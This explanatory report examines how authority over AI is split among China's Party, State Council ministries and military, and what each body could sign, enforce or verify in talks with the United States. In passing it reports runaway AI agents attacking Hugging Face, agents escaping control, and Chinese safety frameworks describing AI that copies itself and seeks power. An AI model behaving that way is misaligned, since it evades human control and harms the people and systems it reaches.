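# Who can negotiate on AI for China: ministries, regulators, the Party and the military

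## How the Chinese party, state and army divide authority

In May 2024 Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on artificial intelligence (AI). The White House listed six bodies on the Chinese side: the Foreign Ministry; the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST); the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning ministry; the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and public AI services; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. In September 2026 the two governments held a dialogue on AI in New York, during trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, named one Chinese official, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and no ministries.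 Neither account mentions anyone from the armed forces.

The two delegations differ so much because authority over AI in China is divided among the party, the government and the army. Each has its own chain of command, and only Xi Jinping commands all three. A foreign government that wants a commitment from China therefore has to choose which person or body to negotiate with, and the choice affects what it can get.

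### Three chains of command

The Communist Party has the highest authority. Its Central Committee elected a 24-member Politburo in October 2022, and the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee make the most important decisions. Xi Jinping has led the Party as general secretary since 2012. Party departments select senior officials, run propaganda and maintain relations with foreign parties, while Party commissions bring senior leaders together to set policy across several ministries. Party bodies sometimes deal with Americans directly. On 12 November 2026, Liu Haixing, head of the Central Committee's International Department, addressed a political dialogue in Beijing with representatives of US political parties and business, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The meeting was about general relations, not AI.

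The State Council is China's central government. The premier runs it with several vice-premiers and state councillors, and it has 26 ministries and bodies of similar rank. Foreigners mostly deal with these bodies because they issue regulations, license companies and handle most negotiations. The State Council does not make policy independently of the Party. In March 2024, the national legislature revised the State Council's organic law to add a duty to uphold the Party's leadership.

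The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs. The State Council includes a Ministry of National Defence, but that ministry handles contacts with foreign armed forces and commands no troops. The official list of results from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 shows a trace of this separation. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the new AI dialogue seventh among eight numbered items, then describes a planned memorandum on crisis communication between "the Chinese and U.S. militaries" in a separate paragraph after the list. The layout of a press release is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how authority is divided.

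Xi heads all three hierarchies, as leader of the Party, chairman of the CMC and president of the state. The presidency carries little power of its own, but it makes him head of state, so he can give an American president a commitment that ministers, Party officials and generals all have to respect. He cannot settle the details in such a meeting. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he told President Donald Trump that the two countries should strengthen coordination against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did not name a ministry that would do this work. Officials or officers below him have to turn such a statement into duties for companies or soldiers, and at their level the three hierarchies are separate.

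### Why a minister has less power than the title suggests

A Chinese minister answers to a vice-premier or state councillor, and above them the premier, whereas an American cabinet secretary answers directly to the president. On important questions, the minister also answers to a Party commission. Most Chinese ministers sit on the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, but few reach the Politburo.

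A minister may not be the most powerful person in the ministry. Nearly every ministry has a Party group, a small committee of its senior officials that decides major policy and personnel questions. The minister usually leads it, but Wan Gang, the minister of science and technology from 2007 to 2018, was not a Communist Party member, and a different official headed the group. Foreign delegations that met Wan were therefore not meeting the head of the committee that made the ministry's main decisions.

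Provinces also limit ministers' authority. A provincial government has the same rank as a ministry, so MIIT cannot give orders to the government of Zhejiang, where the AI companies Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. MIIT's published rules do apply to companies there, but a ministry often relies on local offices for inspections and penalties, and the province controls those offices' staff and budgets.

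### Administrative rank

Chinese officials track these relations through administrative rank, the formal grade that every public body and official holds. The Civil Servant Law sets out ten grades of leading posts, from the national level down to the township. The premier holds the first grade, vice-premiers the second, ministers and provincial governors the third, vice-ministers the fourth and the directors-general of ministry departments the fifth. A body can instruct those below it in its own hierarchy but cannot give a binding order to a body of equal rank.

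Suppose that the United States proposes a joint programme for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before companies release them. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which manages research programmes and research ethics, wants its own institutes to run the Chinese tests. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees industry and many technical standards, wants the job too. The two ministers hold the same rank, so neither can overrule the other. Their staffs exchange drafts, but MIIT cannot publish its own version alone, because the Legislation Law requires departments that share a subject to issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. If the ministries still disagree, they appeal to the vice-premier who supervises the field, who can decide the matter or refer it higher. A dispute involving the Cyberspace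 Administration of China (CAC) might take another route, since the CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission and can bring its case to the leaders who sit on it.

Ministries do reach agreement this way. Seven bodies, including the CAC, MIIT and MOST, jointly issued China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services. But the process takes time and is hard to see from outside. An American negotiator waiting for an answer cannot easily tell whether the ministries are still arguing or the leadership has decided to stall.

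The two delegations also differed in rank. Yang Tao, who co-chaired the Geneva talks for China, was director-general of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the ministry's published summary of the meeting, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. That put him three grades below a vice-premier. A director-general can present a position the ministries have already agreed on and carry proposals home, but he has no authority over the other ministries in his delegation. He Lifeng, as a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, outranks every minister and can press the ministries he supervises for a decision, but he still has no command over the PLA.

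### Signing, enforcing and verifying

A counterpart's usefulness depends only partly on seniority. Committing China to an agreement involves three different powers, and a body can hold one of them without the others.

The power to sign is the authority to accept a commitment in the name of the state, the government or a department. The power to enforce is the authority to make companies, agencies or troops comply with that commitment. The power to verify is the ability to show the other side that China is keeping its word, for example by opening test records or letting outside experts repeat a measurement.

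For example, the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to establish in September 2026 involves three tasks. A diplomat or a vice-premier can accept the arrangement for China and say which events it covers. Chinese companies must then report their accidents to the state promptly, including the embarrassing ones, which requires a regulator that can demand the information and punish companies that withhold it. The third and hardest task is to show American officials, if a year passes without a report, whether there were no incidents or China failed to report them. A signed agreement would not settle this, nor would a strict regulator whose files stay closed. American officials would need evidence from people with technical access to the models.

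For this reason the Foreign Ministry, the civilian regulators, the Party commissions, the army and the technical institutes must each pass three tests. Doing well on one is little evidence of doing well on the others. The tests apply to any commitment about AI, but their difficulty depends on the subject.

### What an agreement on AI might cover

The mildest proposals concern testing models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange binds no company, so almost any competent ministry could take part. A promise that no developer will release an untested frontier model is a much larger undertaking, because some authority would need the power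 to stop a release. Gilad Abiri, in a column for the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wanted the talks to move in this direction because an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, which leaves open what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

Incident reporting is further along, since both governments have accepted the principle. Bessent's examples of the dangers were AI agents that escape control and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, also reported that he held OpenAI's management responsible for an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. An accident of that sort begins inside a company, and a government must learn of it before it can warn another government. On the Chinese side, the work would therefore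 fall mainly to civilian regulators.

Military uses of AI involve a different set of people. Before the Geneva talks, the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024). A commitment to keep humans in control of such weapons governs how armed forces build and operate their command systems. In China, the CMC would have to give those orders and the PLA would have to follow them, but the delegation in Geneva included neither. Xi's wording in Shenzhen, that AI should remain under human control, is broad enough to cover both a missile and a company's procedure for shutting down a faulty agent. That breadth makes the wording easier for two presidents to agree on, but it leaves unsettled which hierarchy would have to act.

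### Official contacts from 2023 to 2026

Presidents have done much of the talking so far. Joe Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should meet, and the Geneva talks followed six months later. They returned to AI in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, as a Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House summit of 24 September, four days after the New York talks, formally launched the dialogue, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The American name for it is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House expected it to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S.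 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said that senior officials would hold it in Shenzhen. Xinhua's report on the presidents' meeting there did not mention it, and in a Caixin column on 24 November, Abiri still described the round as due that month. The presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

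| Date | Place | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Presidents |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Director-general (China); White House senior director and State Department acting envoy (US) |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Presidents |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Presidents |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Vice-premier (China); Treasury secretary (US) |
| 24 September 2026 | Washington | Presidents |
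| November 2026 (planned) | Shenzhen | Senior officials |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Presidents |
| December 2026 (expected) | Miami | Presidents |

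## The Foreign Ministry and the legal power to sign for China

Foreign governments usually take a proposal to the Foreign Ministry first, and Chinese law gives them good reason to. The foreign minister can sign an agreement for China without presenting credentials, and his ministry handles most of the formalities of treaty-making. But he cannot settle an agreement's content alone, because the State Council has to approve it. Once China has signed, his ministry has almost no way to make AI companies comply.

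### The departments that deal with AI

The Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs manages relations with the United States, and its director-general, Yang Tao, co-chaired the Geneva talks. Its diplomats prepare leaders' meetings and negotiate wording, but they do not regulate technology. Their role in the newer dialogue is uncertain because He Lifeng represented China in New York, and in October 2026 the ministry referred a question about the dialogue to other authorities. The ministry's spokesmen still give China's general position. Asked in September whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide, spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

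The Department of Arms Control handles military AI, including the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation there supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. China defined these narrowly, as weapons that act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately and can learn beyond what their designers expected. A weapon with an off switch falls outside that definition, so the ban would restrict the PLA very little. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on regulating military uses of AI. China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in 2024.

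The same department handles nuclear arms control with the United States. Its director-general, Sun Xiaobo, met an American assistant secretary of state in Washington in November 2023. In July 2024 the ministry announced that China had suspended further talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had been the diplomatic channel best suited to discussing AI in nuclear command.

Two other departments have supporting roles. The Department of International Organizations and Conferences covers the United Nations, where in July 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The Department of Treaty and Law works on the legal form of China's agreements.

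### In whose name China signs

The Government Administration Council (1951), then China's cabinet, decided that the Foreign Ministry should handle all treaties and agreements. More bodies now share the work. Under the Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (1990), the State Council concludes treaties and leads the ministry, which administers the details. China can make an agreement in the name of the state, the government or a single department.

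| In the name of | Who decides on the Chinese draft | Who authorises the signatory |
|---|---|---|
| The People's Republic of China | The State Council, on a proposal from the Foreign Ministry or from another department jointly with it | The premier or the foreign minister |
| The Government | The State Council, on a proposal from the Foreign Ministry or from a department that has consulted it; for specialised business, a department with the State Council's consent | The premier or the foreign minister |
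| A government department | The department, consulting the Foreign Ministry if necessary | The head of the department |

Before making a department-level agreement on AI, a department must ask the State Council for a decision if the matter is of major importance or falls partly within another department's powers. MIIT could probably agree by itself to exchange technical standards with an American agency. If the agreement also required companies to report incidents to the CAC, MIIT would have to consult the CAC and ask the State Council for a decision. Most AI agreements of any consequence would involve the powers of more than one department.

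The law also sets out who needs "full powers", a document in which a state authorises a person to sign for it. The premier and the foreign minister do not need one, nor does a department head signing for that department or an ambassador signing an agreement with the host country. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which China joined in 1997, extends the exemption to heads of state. American officials could therefore rely on a treaty signature from Xi, Premier Li Qiang or Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Vice-Premier He Lifeng is on neither list, so he would need a document signed by the premier or the foreign minister, which is a formality if the leadership wants the agreement.

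Provinces and cities cannot make treaties unless the constitution, a law or the State Council authorizes them to, as China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022) explains. Without that authorization, Zhejiang could not make a treaty with the United States about the AI companies in the province.

### When the legislature must vote

Some agreements also need a vote by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. Under the 1990 law, these include political treaties, such as those on peace or friendship, and agreements on borders, extradition and judicial assistance. A vote is also required for any agreement that departs from existing Chinese law or that the parties have made subject to ratification. The president then ratifies the agreement in accordance with the committee's decision.

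For AI, the provision on conflicts with Chinese law could matter most. An agreement that let American experts examine a Chinese company's models or test records might conflict with the Data Security Law of 2021 or the rules on state secrets. The clauses that would give China's partners real evidence are therefore the most likely to need a committee vote. The committee is unlikely to reject an agreement the leadership supports, but a vote delays the agreement and makes the concession public.

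On 16 July 2026 Wang Yi signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on behalf of the Chinese government, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the NPC Standing Committee voted to ratify it on 6 November. The committee's published decision is one sentence long and contains no reservation. Ratification came less than four months after signature, which suggests that the Chinese system can move quickly when the leadership has already chosen the outcome.

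### What the law gives the military

The 1990 law does not mention the CMC. Every procedure in it goes through the State Council or one of its departments. The NPC Standing Committee later passed *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which sets out the powers of each state body. Article 12 confirms that the State Council concludes treaties and agreements. Under Article 13, the CMC "organizes and conducts international military exchanges and cooperation" and exercises any other foreign-relations powers it has under the constitution and other laws.

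The legislature's constitutional office reviewed the constitution's provisions on foreign relations in its opinion on the draft of the 2023 Foreign Relations Law. It listed powers for the National People's Congress, its Standing Committee, the president and the State Council, but none for the Central Military Commission.

This complicates any agreement on AI in nuclear command. The State Council has the legal power to conclude it, but the forces that would carry it out take their orders from the CMC. The Ministry of National Defence can sign an agreement in its own name, but it commands no troops. Xi can resolve this personally, since he chairs the CMC and ratifies treaties as president. Neither law describes how the State Council and the CMC should consult each other before a text reaches him.

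### From mandate to signature

Suppose the two governments want to turn their planned channel for AI incidents into an agreement that requires each to notify the other of a serious accident within 24 hours. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry or a department such as the CAC would propose negotiations and draft a text. If the CAC wrote the draft, it would have to consult the Foreign Ministry. MIIT and other departments would also want a say if the text affected their powers or the companies they oversee.

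The State Council's regulations on treaties, in force since January 2023, add two checks. Legal staff in the departments concerned must review the text before signature, and must consult the Ministry of Justice if they find a conflict with Chinese law or with China's existing treaties. The government must also report any treaty involving vital national interests, including security and the economy, to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). An agreement with the United States on dangerous AI would almost certainly qualify. The 2023 law also makes a "central leading body for foreign affairs" responsible for policy and coordination. In practice, this body is the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

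The draft then goes to the State Council. If the State Council approves it, it appoints a representative, and negotiations can proceed on that text. Under the 1990 law, the draft must go back to the State Council if the talks require major changes, but the law does not define "major". A delegation could probably accept a deadline of 36 hours instead of 24 without returning to the State Council. If the Americans asked to send engineers to examine the failed model, the Chinese delegates would have to take the request home, and the ministries would have to consult again.

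After signature, the agreement goes to the NPC Standing Committee if it needs ratification, or to the State Council if it needs approval. Otherwise the department in charge files it with the State Council, or registers it with the Foreign Ministry if a department made it in its own name. If the two countries' domestic procedures differ, the agreement takes effect after both have completed their procedures and notified each other in diplomatic notes. The regulations set time limits for many of these steps, as China Justice Observer noted, but ministries can still fail to agree on a draft.

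In March 2017 the government published the Foreign Ministry's draft of the regulations for comment. According to *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements* (Chang 2024), nothing further appeared until October 2022, when the State Council issued a text under a different title. Outsiders never learned what had happened in between. An AI agreement could also drop out of public view while officials were still working on it.

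### Treaties, memoranda and readouts

A treaty binds the state under international law, whatever its title, and remains binding after a change of minister. To amend or leave a treaty, the 1990 law requires China to follow a procedure like the one it used to conclude it. Article 30 of the 2023 law requires the state to carry out its treaty obligations in good faith, and Article 31 adds that implementation must not harm sovereignty, national security or public interests. An official could cite Article 31 within China to avoid opening an AI laboratory to foreigners, but the Vienna Convention does not let a state use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

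A memorandum of understanding is harder to classify. The United Nations' *Definition of key terms used in the UN Treaty Collection* includes memoranda among the instruments that can bind states, but governments also use the name for texts they do not intend to be binding. In *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a set of guidelines for the Organization of American States, Hollis (2020) distinguishes treaties from political commitments and from agreements between individual institutions. The wording is often the best clue, since "shall" or a clause on entry into force suggests a legal duty, and "intend" or "should" suggests that the text is not binding.

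Chinese ministries sign many such texts. Chang counted as many as 64 documents from Xi's visit to France, Serbia and Hungary in May 2024, including ministerial memoranda and letters of intent. The *Memorandum of China and California* (2023), on low-carbon development, names the NDRC, China's planning ministry, and California's state government as its parties, not the two countries. A similar memorandum on AI testing could commit one Chinese ministry to meet, exchange methods and report results, but it would not give that ministry authority over other ministries or the army.

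A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting. The other side does not sign it and may publish something different, so a statement in it normally creates no legal duty. However, in 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia amounted to a binding agreement. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control is not backed by a comparable jointly signed document.

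| Text | Whom it binds | Chinese approval |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The state, under international law | State Council; NPC Standing Committee for important treaties |
| Memorandum between departments | Usually the departments, legally or politically according to its wording | The department; State Council if the matter is major or shared |
| Sentence in a readout | Nobody in law; officials politically, if a leader said it | No treaty procedure |

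Inside China, a leader's words can still carry great weight. The Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked about possible AI talks in July 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to implement the two presidents' "important consensus". Such a phrase gives a ministry political cover to start work. But it does not specify what MIIT or the CAC should require of companies, and it contains no article that American officials could accuse China of breaking.

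### The ministry's strongest ground

The Foreign Ministry's multilateral diplomacy has produced proposals as well as statements. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called for testing systems based on levels of risk, human control of AI, and talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development, a complaint aimed largely at American export controls. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 turned these themes into 13 points, including one on sharing information about threats. Neither document is a treaty or imposes duties on companies.

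Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference where China released the 2025 plan, and warned there of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Within a year the ministry had a treaty ready, which representatives of 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026. The ministry kept recruiting, and on 31 July representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam added their signatures in the presence of Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

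By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members. Guo Jiakun said that day that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and would continue setting up the organisation, Xinhua reported. Treaties of this kind usually need several ratifications to take effect, so the WAICO agreement was probably not yet in force. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among the members and notes that WAICO is outside the UN system. That is somewhat at odds with the ministry's insistence on the United Nations as the main channel, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

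Guo described the focus of WAICO's early work as practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. This work has little to do with restraining frontier models. China has offered those countries 5,000 places in AI training, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). The conference also produced an action plan on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). These diplomatic gains show that the ministry can get dozens of governments to agree on a text. But most of those governments have no frontier developers, so the ministry did not have to ask anyone to slow down or open a laboratory to inspection.

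### Influence over Chinese developers

The Foreign Ministry does not license AI services, inspect models or fine companies. Article 14 of the 2023 law lets it guide and coordinate other departments' dealings with foreigners, but not their domestic work. Under Article 35, however, when the UN Security Council adopts binding sanctions, the ministry issues a notice that every organisation and person in China must obey. Even then, other departments and provincial governments take the practical measures. An AI pledge made through WAICO or with the United States would not trigger that article.

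Diplomatic commitments can still change domestic rules if the leadership wants them to. According to the constitutional office's opinion, around the time China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the legislature revised its foreign investment and intellectual property laws and carried out a large-scale review of existing laws and regulations. The Foreign Ministry could likewise use a binding AI agreement to press regulators for new rules. But the trade terms were detailed and enforceable, and the foreign trade ministry, not the Foreign Ministry, led the negotiations. For AI, the CAC, MIIT and other civilian bodies have the corresponding expertise and powers over companies, so the Foreign Ministry would need them to write any duty on developers into Chinese rules.

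## What each civilian ministry and regulator controls

Five civilian bodies write most of the rules that Chinese AI companies follow: the CAC, MIIT, MOST, the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which controls technology exports. The police and the Ministry of State Security can intervene in any of their fields. Each of the five could make a foreign government a useful promise about its own work. But a frontier model falls under several of these bodies between training and release, and some of the steps are not clearly the responsibility of any of them.

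### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The CAC, best known for censoring the internet, also has the most direct power over AI companies. Its first AI rules covered recommendation algorithms, from March 2022, and synthetic text, voices and images, from January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the law firm Han Kun (2026), explains that both sets of rules require a company to file its algorithm with the CAC if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The interim measures of 2023 extended this approach to generative AI.

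A developer that wants to offer its own model to the Chinese public first tests it, then sends the results, the test questions and a list of blocked keywords to the provincial cyberspace office. The office checks the application before passing it to the CAC in Beijing. An app that only calls a model already on the CAC's list needs a simpler local registration.

Another 133 generative AI services completed the national filing in September and October 2026, including three that run on phones, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October, a total of 1,245 services had completed the filing, and local offices had registered 955 applications. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the number of filed services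 grew by two-thirds in ten months.

This is officially a filing, but for chatbots it works much like a licence in practice, because companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch one in China. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, explains that a licence would let the government decide which models go online, whereas a simple register would mean light supervision.

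The assessment concentrates on politically forbidden content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms. *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, noted that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging frontier risks. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could therefore pass the assessment.

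The CAC has begun to address more extreme risks. Safety frameworks published under its guidance in 2024 and 2025 described AI that copies itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A third version followed in September 2026. These frameworks are guidance and create no penalties. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents, under which developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

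The CAC could promise another government that public chatbots in China will pass a specified test and that companies will report serious incidents to the CAC. Rules in force since November 2025 already give most network operators four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident. The CAC could not promise that Chinese developers will never publish the weights of a dangerous model (the numerical parameters that let anyone with enough hardware run it), because the filing system covers services, not downloadable files.

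### The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology

MIIT deals with the widest part of the supply chain, including chips, servers, telecom networks, industrial software and robots. It licenses telecom businesses, but it influences most AI companies through funding, pilot projects and standards. According to Caixin, MIIT said in October 2026 that a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had invested in projects and that China had more than 6,600 AI companies. China has formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a report on an MIIT vice-minister's press conference. Most Chinese standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes them compulsory, so the total is a poor guide to what developers must do.

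The ministry also collects information on security flaws. Under rules that MIIT, the CAC and the police issued in 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must report it to MIIT within two days. The same rules forbid researchers from sharing details of unpublished flaws with any foreigner except the product's maker. This could obstruct cooperation on AI testing. If a Chinese laboratory found that a model could discover new flaws in widely used software, it could not send American officials the details of those flaws, which would be the most convincing evidence.

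An agreement on how to measure a model's hacking ability would suit MIIT well, because the ministry could turn the method into a Chinese standard. MIIT could not promise to keep an unsafe chatbot offline, because that is the CAC's decision. It is also responsible for the industry's growth, so it might be reluctant to enforce anything that delays releases. Foreign officials may soon have to deal with a new minister. The legislature removed Li Lecheng from the post on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported, without giving a reason or naming a successor.

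### The Ministry of Science and Technology

MOST once led Chinese AI policy. After the State Council published a national AI plan in 2017, the ministry coordinated the work, set up advisory committees and directed money to research, while the CAC played only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

A reorganisation in March 2023 took much of this work away from MOST. MIIT took over policy for high-tech industries and the supervision of science parks, and other ministries took research programmes in agriculture and social development. MOST also stopped reviewing and managing individual research projects, which it left to specialised agencies. But it became the office of a new Party commission on science and technology, which may have given it better access to the leadership.

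MOST's main instrument on AI is ethics review. Rules that it and nine other bodies issued in 2023 require universities, institutes and companies to set up an ethics committee if their AI research touches on sensitive questions. A short list of riskier projects needs a second review by outside experts. The list includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could affect safety or health. These are among the few Chinese rules that apply to AI before it becomes a product. Their weakness is that the organisation's own committee decides first, and a company could easily treat a general-purpose model as outside the list.

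MOST also shares the field of AI ethics with MIIT. MIIT published a draft of separate AI ethics rules in August 2025, and AI ethics review regulations followed in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

MOST is a natural partner for scientific exchange. It manages China's side of the science and technology agreement with the United States, which the two governments extended for five years in December 2024. But the extension covers only basic research, and the State Department said it would not support critical and emerging technologies. MOST could agree to a joint workshop on evaluating models or an exchange of ethics guidelines, but it could not commit a company to postponing a release.

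### The National Development and Reform Commission

The NDRC drafts the five-year plans, approves large investment projects and steers public money. In AI it works mainly on infrastructure. In 2022 the NDRC and three other bodies approved a national network of eight computing hubs, several of them in western regions with cheap electricity. In 2023 the government created the National Data Administration under the NDRC, which took over some planning work from the CAC.

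The State Council issued the "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 and told the NDRC to coordinate it. The plan aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials will want to show progress towards these targets, but the plan creates no legal duties for developers.

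Local governments do much of the practical work. In 2026 Shanghai offered companies vouchers towards the cost of renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). That commission is the city's counterpart to MIIT, although the NDRC coordinates the national plan. An American official would have to ask at several levels of government to learn where AI subsidies go.

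NDRC officials also speak about safety. In June 2026 Vice-Minister Zhou Haibing said China would explore cooperation on AI oversight, according to *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk's scenarios for how Beijing would handle a Chinese model as capable as Mythos, a powerful hacking model from the American company Anthropic. Such statements do not give the NDRC any power to inspect models.

The NDRC would matter most in an agreement to limit or count the computing power that companies use for training. ChinaTalk noted that no outsider has a reliable estimate of China's AI computing capacity, because satellite images of a data centre do not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. The NDRC could promise to share figures on large projects, although it could not tell from them what a company was training.

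### The Ministry of Commerce

MOFCOM has long negotiated binding terms with foreign governments, and it already works with American officials in the trade talks where the AI dialogue began. Its main legal instrument on AI is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), MOFCOM and MOST proposed adding 23 AI technologies related to large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

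The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but its registration requirement applied immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or comes under foreign control. It must state who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose.

According to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data" (its most sensitive category), AI that generates malicious code, and some high-performance agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Exporting AI that helps people find security flaws would require a licence.

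The controls would have generous exceptions. Companies that release AI technology as open source would receive automatic licences, according to Xinhua. The catalogue would not cover technology already in the public domain or access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but would be treated more leniently if the developer used its own cloud there.

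MOFCOM's spokesman said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The ban on malicious-code tools fits that aim. However, the catalogue does nothing about dangerous models inside China and still lets foreigners use restricted models through an API, so it protects Chinese technology better than it protects people from AI. Concordia AI's analysts concluded in an *AI Safety in China* headline that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

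MOFCOM worked with other agencies on the draft. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 MOFCOM was leading talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that the NDRC was also involved. MOFCOM later said that it and MOST had consulted industry regulators, research institutes and major companies before publishing the draft. The exemption for open source suggests that the companies' interests influenced the draft, although China's wish to supply developing countries with open models could also explain the exemption.

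MOFCOM could promise to approve or refuse particular exports, or to tell the United States about changes to its catalogue. It has no authority to make a developer test a model that stays in China.

### The police and the Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, inspects computer networks and investigates hacking and fraud. It could promise to help trace a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into American systems. Its investigations mostly begin after something has gone wrong, and it has no general programme for testing models.

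The Ministry of State Security handles counter-intelligence and foreign intelligence. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The Counter-Espionage Law and the rules on state secrets allow the ministry to treat the transfer of technical data to foreigners as a security matter. The ministry is unlikely to offer the Americans much itself, but it could stop another ministry from opening a laboratory to them.

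### How seven bodies wrote one rule

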